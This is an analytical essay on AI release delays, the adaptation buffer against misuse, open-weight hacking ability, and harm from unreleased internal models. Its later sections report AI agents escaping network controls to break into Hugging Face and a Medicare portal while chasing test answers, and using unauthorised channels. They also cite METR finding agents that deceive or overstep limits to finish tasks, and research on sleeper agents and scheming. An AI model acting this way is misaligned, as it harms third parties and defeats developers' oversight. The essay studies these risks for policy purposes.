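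Gabashvili recommends also giving the date of the last test. This takes equally little effort, and would let readers tell whether the researchers chose an old model or the paper took a long time to appear. The VERSIO-AI checklist includes the date too, but Gringras and Salahshoor's paper and the checklist's separate specification differ on whether leaving it out should lead to rejection.

Authors could also state how far their model was from the frontier. Gringras and Salahshoor offer a free web tool that looks up this gap for a published paper, so the main work is keeping the number current. The number needs a date, because the frontier moves, and the name of the index, because the gap depends on which one is used. The same papers have a median gap of 10.45 points on the ECI and 5 on the Artificial Analysis index. The number can also mislead readers about specialised models, which may score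 poorly on a general index and still be very good at their own task.

Rerunning a test on a frontier reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as running it on a smaller model from the same company. A test that costs $200 on the smaller model could cost $2,000 to $20,000 on the frontier model, before paying any experts to mark the answers. Gringras and Salahshoor want research funders to pay for access to frontier models, but they haven't estimated how much this would narrow the gap.

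Repeating an old test exactly can be harder than running a new one, because the model may have been withdrawn. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026. That was about four months after its release, less than the 137 days a journal typically takes to publish a paper. Researchers could still use GPT-5.1 through the API, but could no longer test it as it ran in ChatGPT.

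Scientists who use models as research tools also have to replace them more often. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 models across more than 108,000 papers that cite them and found that the period of heavy scientific use was 23% shorter for each later year of release. The study excluded models that were still gaining users, which may make recent lifespans look shorter, but the result held when it also excluded models below a minimum age. Each replacement takes work, and the new model's results may not be comparable with the old one's.

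Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest treating the model as replaceable in clinical trials. A trial could test a way of working, such as a doctor checking an AI's diagnosis, and switch to newer models as they come out. This would leave less certainty about each model. If 400 patients are split evenly between two versions, the margin of error for each is about 1.4 times as wide as it would be with all 400. The trial could still show whether the way of working helps, if the versions don't differ too much.

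Gabashvili proposes releasing the test materials and results before peer review, with the model version and date attached. Readers would get the evidence sooner but would have to judge unreviewed work themselves. The proposal would not shorten the time before a journal receives the paper, which has typically been 299 days.

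## Whether the delay gives society time to prepare

The months before a dangerous AI ability becomes widespread can make people safer if they use the time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner describes an "adaptation buffer", a limited period when we already know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI but they can't do it yet. She argues that governments should use this period to build defences instead of trying to stop the ability from ever spreading.

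### Why Toner rejects nonproliferation

Toner replies to a strategy from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards that stop models from helping with attacks. She accepts most of their reasoning, agreeing that AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release an engineered virus, that some people would try, and that we can't reliably stop them today. But she disagrees with the goal of preventing access indefinitely.

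A policy can target the frontier or a fixed level of ability. Training a frontier model takes a huge computing cluster, so governments can keep track of the few companies that have one. But a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox in a garage, gets cheaper to reproduce every year. Toner compares this with a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Similarly, a government that wanted to keep a fixed AI ability out of everyone's hands would end up monitoring people's gaming PCs.

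Toner still supports some delay. Developers can lengthen the buffer by waiting before they publish the weights of models that match the frontier, and forecasters and testers can do so by recognising dangerous abilities sooner. She limits the argument to misuse because society has often adapted to criminals using new tools but has never had to adapt to machines more capable than people.

### What people could do with the time

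*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts possible defences by where they act in a chain of events: a developer creates an ability, the ability spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Nonproliferation acts on the first two steps, while adaptation takes those as given and acts on the other three.

| Type of measure | Aim | Against emails that trick staff into giving criminals access | Against attacks on infrastructure |
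|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make the harmful use harder or more costly | Make staff names and contact details hard to find | International justice agreements |
| Defence | Stop the attempt from succeeding | Train staff and limit who can see sensitive files | AI-assisted cyber defence |
| Remedy | Limit the damage afterward | Plant false documents among the real ones | Spare capacity and plans for rapid repair |

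Bernardi and colleagues give these as illustrations and don't assess how well they work. Still, preparation involves more than fixing software. A hospital with good backups can recover from a ransomware attack whether or not AI helped the attackers, so it can prepare without knowing exactly what the next model will be able to do.

### When the delay is long enough

The delay protects a defender only if

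time to learn + time to build + time to install < time until the ability is widespread

The delay and the time people take to learn of an ability are both measured from when the first model gains it. The time to learn can be negative if people see the ability coming. People start building a defence once they know of the ability. When the defence is ready, they start installing it on the machines or in the buildings that need it. Installation time differs between organisations, so the same delay can be long enough for a bank but too short for a small clinic.

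The main objections to Toner's approach concern particular parts of this inequality. One is that some attacks may have no affordable defence. If a water company would need to replace all its control equipment to be safe but can't afford to, its time to install is effectively infinite, and an extra six months doesn't help. Toner admits that overhauling the security of critical infrastructure may turn out to be extremely difficult. In such cases the remaining options are to limit the spread of the ability or to prepare for the damage.

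The buffer may also be too short. Toner worries that somebody could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Society would then have almost no time to prepare, because people would already have the weights on their machines. Several new threats could also arrive at once, and the same few experts would have to deal with all of them.

A third objection is that relying on adaptation is unfair, because the people who have to adapt usually didn't choose the risk. A hospital adapts more slowly than attackers do, and even if it finishes in time, it has had to pay for extra security because of a model that somebody else built and profits from. Bernardi and colleagues' remedies include compensation schemes, which could shift some of the cost back if developers paid for them. But strict nonproliferation would also burden people who had no say, including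 everyone whose computer the government had to monitor.

### Hacking ability after Mythos Preview

Hacking is the best test so far of whether the delay is long enough for society to prepare, because both the start and end of the delay can be dated. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models trail by the 4 to 7 months AISI gives for hacking, they would reach similar ability between 7 August and 7 November 2026. AISI described this lag as time for defenders to prepare, but not as a forecast.

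Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 4.2 months after Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had specifically trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise, and at first gave access only to selected security partners. The weights came out the same month. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* compares it with Claude Mythos 5:

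| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on real flaws | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, six hours | Attack-building tasks completed | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was level at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them, so the buffer for finding flaws ended before the buffer for exploiting them. The security company Irregular found a similar limit. In its simulations, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

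On 29 September, 5.7 months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that models with similar capabilities had arrived. Epoch AI, which has no competing model to sell, got a more ambiguous result. In mid-October it put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier, a range that runs from mid-March, before the Mythos Preview announcement, to mid-April, after it. A clearer case came on 4 November, 6.9 months after the announcement, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reports that the model did about as well as Mythos 5 on three simulated networks.

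Open-weight models therefore caught up roughly when expected, and defenders had four to seven months to prepare. Some may have had less, because that estimate holds only if safeguards stopped criminals from misusing closed models in the meantime. GPT-5.5, for example, went on general sale in April, and AISI had already bypassed an early version of its safeguards.

Defenders also had trouble seeing how much had changed. Epoch AI explains that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits (working attacks on a flaw), but that both models scored close to the maximum on many of the first benchmarks used to compare them. Harder tests came later. A security team that relied on the early scores could have underestimated the threat and started preparing late.

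### What early access achieved

Anthropic tried to use the buffer as Toner suggests through Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. The project grew to about 200 organisations, according to SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding*. By late May, after seven weeks, participants had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and 271 in an early build of Firefox. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes some of the Firefox flaws, including a 20-year-old one. These results are impressive because people had been looking for flaws in this code for decades.

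The figure of 10,000 is Anthropic's own count of flaws found, not flaws fixed. Epoch AI (2026) provides an independent measure by counting CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of security flaws. It counted about 1,550 entries of high or critical severity from notable organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before the Mythos Preview announcement. This supports the claim that defenders were finding far more flaws, but it doesn't show how many they found with Mythos Preview, because OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak and others were also using AI to look for flaws.

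The two numbers also suggest a backlog. Even if every entry in June had come from Glasswing, publishing 10,000 flaws at that rate would take

10,000 / 1,550 ≈ 6.5 months

Counted from the start of June, that period ends in mid-December, well after GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. The estimate is rough because not every flaw gets its own entry and the rate may have risen since June.

Companies then have to install the fixes. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) points out that security teams often have to check that a fix won't crash their systems, and that many fixes require downtime. Most cyberattacks already target known flaws that companies haven't fixed on their own machines. The counts of flaws found and published don't cover installation, so we can't use them to determine how many computers became safer before August.

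The programmer jyn writes in *a year to fix security* that Glasswing and Daybreak have done a lot of good, but points out that almost anyone with some savings can now run GLM-5.3-flash, another version of Z.ai's model, day and night. A defender who fixed a flaw in June may have avoided an attack in September, but one who was still waiting for a maintenance window got no benefit from the early discovery.

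Early access also leaves some defenders out. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted release of Mythos, and argued that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software need the same tools. The company published a list of 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects. Z.ai makes a good case for giving more defenders access, but that doesn't require releasing the weights to everyone. Its own tiered programme for selected partners was another way to provide access.

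### When a fix reveals the flaw

Fixing software can also help attackers. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before users receive it in an update, and an attacker who reads the fix may be able to work out the flaw. The time between the fix's publication and the update is called the *patch gap*. Glasswing's discoveries lead to more fixes, and each published fix starts a second, much shorter race between attackers and the people who have to install it.

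Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview in this race earlier in 2026. The model built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes and another 8 from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, although Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. Axios reports that the slowest took about 5.7 hours. At the time, only trusted partners could use the model.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested for Epoch AI whether an open-weight model could use Firefox's security fixes to build a working attack. To imitate an unsophisticated hacker with little money, they gave GLM-5.3 simple tools, up to 48 hours for each version of Firefox, and only information that was public on the day that version came out. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla had described the fixes as ordinary improvements, without details of the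 flaws. The model was told to look for fixes that had not reached the stable version, then worked without further help. It had to create a web page that could take a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards stopped the work, although the experimenters presented it to the model as a security exercise.

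The result has several limits:

- The $1,000 excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including building a realistic offline environment and running early tests.
- The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate flaw that nobody had published. The team reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so similar attacks should now be harder.
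- GLM-5.3 failed against Google Chrome, on which the team also spent about $100,000. Stronger models or better instructions might still succeed.
- The team tested whether an attack was possible. It makes no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

Even so, these times are a problem for Mozilla, which now updates Firefox every week. If a fix appears in the public code at a random moment in the week and reaches users in the next update, it is public for an average of 3.5 days before then. An attacker who needs two days to turn the fix into an exploit would finish before the update for 5 fixes out of 7, and one who needs 12 hours would finish first for 13 out of 14. The real odds are worse for users who don't install updates at once, but better where the attacker can't build an exploit at all.

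Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them from test versions to users faster, and not publishing fixes together when an attacker could combine the flaws. These steps all reduce the time to install, and they are fairly easy for a company like Mozilla, which controls both the code and the updates. Secrecy helps less if the source code was never public, because AI is getting better at reading compiled programs, as the Windows result showed.

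A real emergency in the same month ended better than the Firefox study might have suggested. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, shipped emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) says that word of the flaws leaked early, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026).

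Thousands of separate organisations had to install the PHP fixes, so this should have been a harder case than Firefox. It's unclear why it went well: site owners may have installed the fixes quickly, the temporary limits may have given them more time, or the attackers may have been slower than people feared. Five days is also too short to rule out unnoticed break-ins. The Firefox study shows what attackers can do with a published fix, but the PHP emergency shows that they don't always do it at scale straight away. Defenders can't count on such a delay, but the BBC's response is worth copying. Limiting access to a site is unpleasant for its users, but it can be done within hours and doesn't depend on a finished fix.

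### Trimming a model's hacking skills

Developers of open-weight models can try to give society more time to prepare by making their models worse at hacking before publishing the weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It noticed that the model's hacking ability kept rising with more training, and traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

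Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test, in which a model has three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
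| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the 57-point improvement since Kimi K3. Most of that improvement seems to come from general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep and its customers pay for.

AISI expected the weights of Kimi K3 at the end of July, about 96 days before those of K3.1 Pro. If the score without the removal had risen steadily over that time, 9.5 points would have taken about 16 days, which gives a rough estimate of the delay. The last points on a test are often the hardest to gain, so the true delay could be longer, but it would probably still be too short for a hospital to replace its old computers.

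DeepSeek's open model matters more. It scored higher than the trimmed Kimi, so an attacker who wanted this particular skill could use it instead. The buffer lasts only until the least cautious capable developer releases a model with the skill, so filtering by one company can lengthen it only if the others do something similar. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to be better at finding flaws while Moonshot was removing such training. Someone with enough data and hardware could also train the missing skills back into a downloaded copy of the trimmed Kimi.

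Moonshot's rule for deciding how much hacking ability to release may be more useful than the filtering. The company says it doesn't want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If all open-weight developers followed such a rule, defenders would have a minimum buffer to plan around. Maier points out that outsiders can't check Moonshot's comparison, because it relies on the company's internal test. Three months would also have been too short for the Glasswing backlog.

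### Why biology needs an earlier start

The inequality is much harder to satisfy for biological misuse. A software company can write a fix in days and send it to millions of computers at once, whereas vaccines need trials, factories and people to give the injections. Scientists developed the first COVID-19 vaccines faster than any before them, but the first authorisation still came about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which is longer than the whole buffer for hacking.

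If a defence takes three years to build and install, and open-weight models follow the frontier by six months, then

time to learn < 6 − 36 = −30 months

People would have to start preparing two and a half years before any model had the ability. Early access for trusted partners gave Glasswing a useful head start, but it can't provide that much time. Only forecasting can, which is why Toner praises AI companies for running trials that measure how much their models help people make biological weapons.

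When she wrote, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. She cites the system card for Deep Research, an AI research assistant from early 2025, in which OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. If open-weight models have followed in biology as quickly as they have elsewhere, that buffer has probably ended. However, AISI warns against inferring the lag for other abilities from its measurements, which cover only hacking.

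Biological attackers also face obstacles that hackers don't. They need materials, equipment and some manual skill, so a capable model alone doesn't give them a weapon. These obstacles make what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance more promising in biology. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and refuse dangerous sequences. Screening works regardless of which model the customer used, and a government can require it much sooner than scientists can develop a new vaccine.

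Toner's other suggestions include better disease monitoring, vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and stockpiles of protective equipment. She offers these as a sketch because she isn't a biosecurity expert. The vaccines and drugs could take many years to develop. Masks and gloves are already in production and can protect people from a virus nobody predicted, so governments can stockpile them before knowing what the next model can do.

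## Harm from models that have not been released

Holding a model back gives defenders more time before criminals can use it, but the developer's staff already work with the model and run agents built on it. The model may also help to create its successor, and thieves can try to steal it. Deployed risk excludes harm from unreleased models, so it can fall while the total harm from AI stays the same or grows.

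### The argument about internal use

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an April 2025 report for Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues expect the most capable systems to start work inside the companies that build them, where AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour. A system that can do some of the researchers' work helps the company build a better system and pull further ahead of its rivals. The company then has less reason to sell access to its best systems.

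An internal system can also do more damage than the public version of the same model. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Companies may also let an internal system read private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, permissions that a customer's chatbot does not have.

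Stix and colleagues focus on two risks. In the first, a company unknowingly gives research work to a *scheming* model, which covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Such a model could use its access to gather resources or skew the safety research meant to detect it. In the second, a company's AI could improve so fast that the company gains enormous economic and political power before any government notices. Both risks were hypothetical in April 2025, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know very little about how companies use their internal systems.

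Delaney and Acharya's article in AI Frontiers gives more attention to theft. A country that steals a released model is still behind the frontier, because the developer already has a better one. To catch up, it has to steal the unreleased model. The article describes cases of weak security, but none in which weights were stolen. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models, and in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

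An unreleased model may be no easier to steal than a released one. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, think it could be harder, so their guide mostly excludes outside hackers. But a theft before release would do more damage. The America First Policy Institute points out that the thief would have better hacking abilities than the government and the companies trying to protect infrastructure. The adaptation buffer would then be reversed, because attackers would get access before defenders.

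An unreleased model can also harm the public through the models that come after it. If it writes training data or grades answers for its successor, its flaws can carry over. Delaney and Acharya cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers built "sleeper agents", models that passed safety tests and then misbehaved when a particular trigger appeared. If a saboteur planted similar behavior in an internal model, that behavior might reach millions of users in the next release. Kwon and Casper describe internal use as "upstream" of public systems because a company's private decisions about its best models shape what it can release and when.

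### The break-in at Hugging Face

In an intrusion that began around 10 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet and away from one another. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research network, then searched other companies' systems for the answers to their test.

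Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1. OpenAI (2026) first described it as a "pre-release" model, but clarified on 28 July that it was an internal-only prototype "never intended for public release". Delaying a release therefore could not have prevented the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, played a smaller part by copying some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset, and that part of the harm is not evidence about unreleased models.

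The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and got login details for the company's messaging platform. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data.

OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test to measure the most they could do. The public version of a model might have refused the same actions, so the break-in is weak evidence of what a released model would do for an ordinary user. But the harm came from testing, which is one of the main reasons for delaying a model's release.

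The agents attacked Hugging Face simply because they were trying to solve the tasks in a test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the break-in. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even one that looked impossible, and some moved on to riskier methods. The attack didn't improve their scores, and many continued it after they already had an answer that OpenAI's grading software would have accepted, because they wrongly believed the answer wasn't enough.

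### The Medicare portal

The other incident happened earlier but became known later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government body. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

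OpenAI told Services Australia, the Australian agency responsible, that it had found no evidence that the model saw patients' records or personal information, deleted anything or kept its access. The direct damage seems to have been small, but the political damage was larger. The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review, and gained another argument for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027.

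The Medicare portal breach was probably also caused by an unreleased model, though the case is less clear than the Hugging Face break-in, which clearly involved one. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the access took place "during internal training and evaluation", and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) calls the system a research model. Both descriptions suggest that outsiders couldn't use the model, and OpenAI was training several research models that month with no plans to release them. But Information Age describes an internal agent without the usual safeguards, which would also fit a released model that OpenAI was running with fewer restrictions.

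The delays are better documented. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of old agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Services Australia had a vulnerable website for 83 days before hearing from OpenAI, whose agent had found the weakness.

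### How easily a developer can stop its own model

Using a model internally is arguably safer than releasing it. At most a few thousand people at a company use an unreleased model, while hundreds of millions use the leading public systems. The company knows who its users are and can monitor what they do. It can also switch the model off, which nobody can do once the weights are published. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated Internal Model 1, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access.

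METR's February and March 2026 assessment of four leading developers' internal models partly supports this view. METR examined whether agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that runs on its own without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company had made a serious effort to shut it down.

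METR based its view of agents' motives on how they behaved on hard tasks. They routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish a task, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial test scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken extreme actions to gain power in the long term. What happened at Hugging Face four months later fits this pattern, because the agents there were trying to pass a test.

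METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, so its reassurance applied only for a short time. The Hugging Face agents don't quite meet METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started them itself. But for days they did something that nobody at OpenAI had approved or knew about. OpenAI ended the activity after investigating, as METR's conclusion would predict, but Hugging Face's own security team had already detected and stopped it on its side.

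A developer can stop a model quickly only if its staff realise that they need to. They had several chances:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message channel, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders who later handled the security response did not know how significant this was |
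| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 5 July | An outage led to a security investigation | Staff repaired the affected system, then restarted the evaluations |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs |

The June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the other entries come from OpenAI's account. If the staff had stopped the tests on 27 June, the agents would not have reached Hugging Face. The alert that ended the runs came 22 days after the June one. It took more than seven weeks to recognise the problem, although the model was easy to switch off.

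An unreleased model has few users, but it can have as many chances to cause harm as a public product, because agents account for most of its use. OpenAI's review that uncovered the Medicare breach covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If an agent did something seriously harmful in one run in a hundred million, a billion runs would produce ten such cases.

An unreleased model can't give bad medical advice to millions of people, encourage delusions in lonely teenagers or help ordinary criminals, unless somebody leaks it. The counter-case is therefore convincing for harm that depends on how many people use a model. It is much weaker for harm by agents, which depends on how many of them are running, what they can access and how soon somebody notices.

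### How internal use widens the gap

An unreleased model that speeds up research also widens the gap between itself and the models the public can use. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so if Claude misjudges who led a piece of work, the figure is directly affected. The rise is large enough that such an error probably doesn't explain all of it.

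Leading 26% of the work doesn't make research 26% faster. Suppose that Claude does a share s of the necessary work in no time at all, and that people do the rest at their old speed. Then research speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

For s = 0.26, this factor is 1.35. If progress speeds up by the same factor, the gap a two-month wait leaves would grow from 2.3 ECI points to 3.2. The gap would double at s = 0.5 and be ten times as large at s = 0.9.

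The calculation is only a rough guide. AI also helps with work that people lead, which would make research faster than the formula suggests. But experiments need chips and time, so a company that comes up with ideas twice as fast may just have more of them waiting for computing time. The recent pace of progress may already include some help from AI.

Other figures from Anthropic are higher, but they measure different things. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. The America First Policy Institute cites Anthropic's report that its staff wrote eight times as much production code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they had on average before 2025. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and Anthropic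 has an interest in showing that its product works.

Faster research may also lengthen the wait if companies become more reluctant to release the models that help their research most, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues expect. The two effects would multiply, so if progress became twice as fast and the wait twice as long, the gap would be four times as large. The America First Policy Institute thinks the gap is already widening because companies now release some models to trusted partners first and to the public later.

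There is little evidence so far that companies are waiting longer to release models, and competition still pushes them to release. Outsiders can also use released models for their own research, so an unreleased model gives a company an advantage only to the extent that it is more capable than the released ones. With a two-month difference, that advantage is modest. It would become important if models soon crossed some threshold, such as being able to run a whole research project without help.

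### What developers have to report

Other industries have rules for dangerous work that apply before anything goes on sale. Stix and colleagues compare AI with biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, and found that these are subject to rules on risk assessment, who may have access and what to tell the government. Delaney and Acharya compare AI with laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. These laboratories must follow safety rules even though they sell nothing to the public.

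AI law has started to address harm from unreleased models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, both explicitly mention internal use, in nearly identical wording. Developers must explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The EU's code of practice addresses internal use less directly. It calls on companies to assess whether a model could automate AI research, and to protect against insider threats and models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems.

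| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Not limited to developers based in California | Models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York | Companies that signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI |
| Regular reports on internal use | Risk summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same | No separate report, but the report on a marketed model must describe its use in building or testing other models |
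| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

The information on reach comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) and METR's January 2026 overview. The rest comes from Delaney and colleagues and from Kwon and Casper.

The two state laws leave developers a lot of freedom. Developers must review their safety measures before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines the word. The summaries don't have to include the underlying test results, and no independent party checks them. Charnock and colleagues write that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what a company should disclose about its internal models. They suggest disclosing, among other things, how long agents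 run without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lawmakers removed assessments of internal use from the bill's public disclosure rules. Summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. Some secrecy is sensible, because a description of a company's defences could help a thief, but it also prevents outside researchers from correcting mistakes. Lawmakers also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

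SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to at least $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents caused far less harm than that, so a company could have written an accurate quarterly summary without mentioning such events.

The incident rules have a lower bar in one respect. According to METR, they include cases in which a model deceptively subverts its developer's controls, which the developer must report within 15 days of discovering them. But the deadline doesn't start until the developer notices, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach. The report goes to the state of California, so an Australian agency with a vulnerable website would still have to wait for the company to contact it.

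Companies constantly modify their internal models, so three months is a long time between summaries. Delaney and colleagues propose that a developer also send an update within 14 days whenever a new model or a serious incident undermines its previous argument that internal use is safe. A weakness of the proposal is that the developer would still decide when its own argument had failed.

In Europe the main uncertainty is whether the law covers models that never reach the market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that it can. The act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", which it defines to include supplying a system for the company's "own use in the Union". This reading is plausible, but a company could argue that a prototype running on American computers is not in use in the Union. Kwon and Casper note that the code's detailed report is due when a model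 goes on the market. For a model that stays internal, regulators mostly have to rely on the company's general safety framework. Internal Model 1 would probably have fallen into that category.

The American executive order of June 2026 has a similar gap, because its voluntary early access covers only models that a developer plans to release. The America First Policy Institute suggests three ways to close it. Officials could interpret the existing scheme to include internal models, the president could require companies to give the government access to them, or companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on the scores of their best internal models and the computing power devoted to them. Reporting would be the least intrusive option, but it would not let the government test a model itself or use it to strengthen defences.

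Under all three options, a model's score on the government's classified hacking benchmark would determine when the duty to disclose starts. But a rule that depends on the score can't prevent harm during the test itself, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking benchmark. Developers would therefore also need rules on how to isolate a model before testing it.
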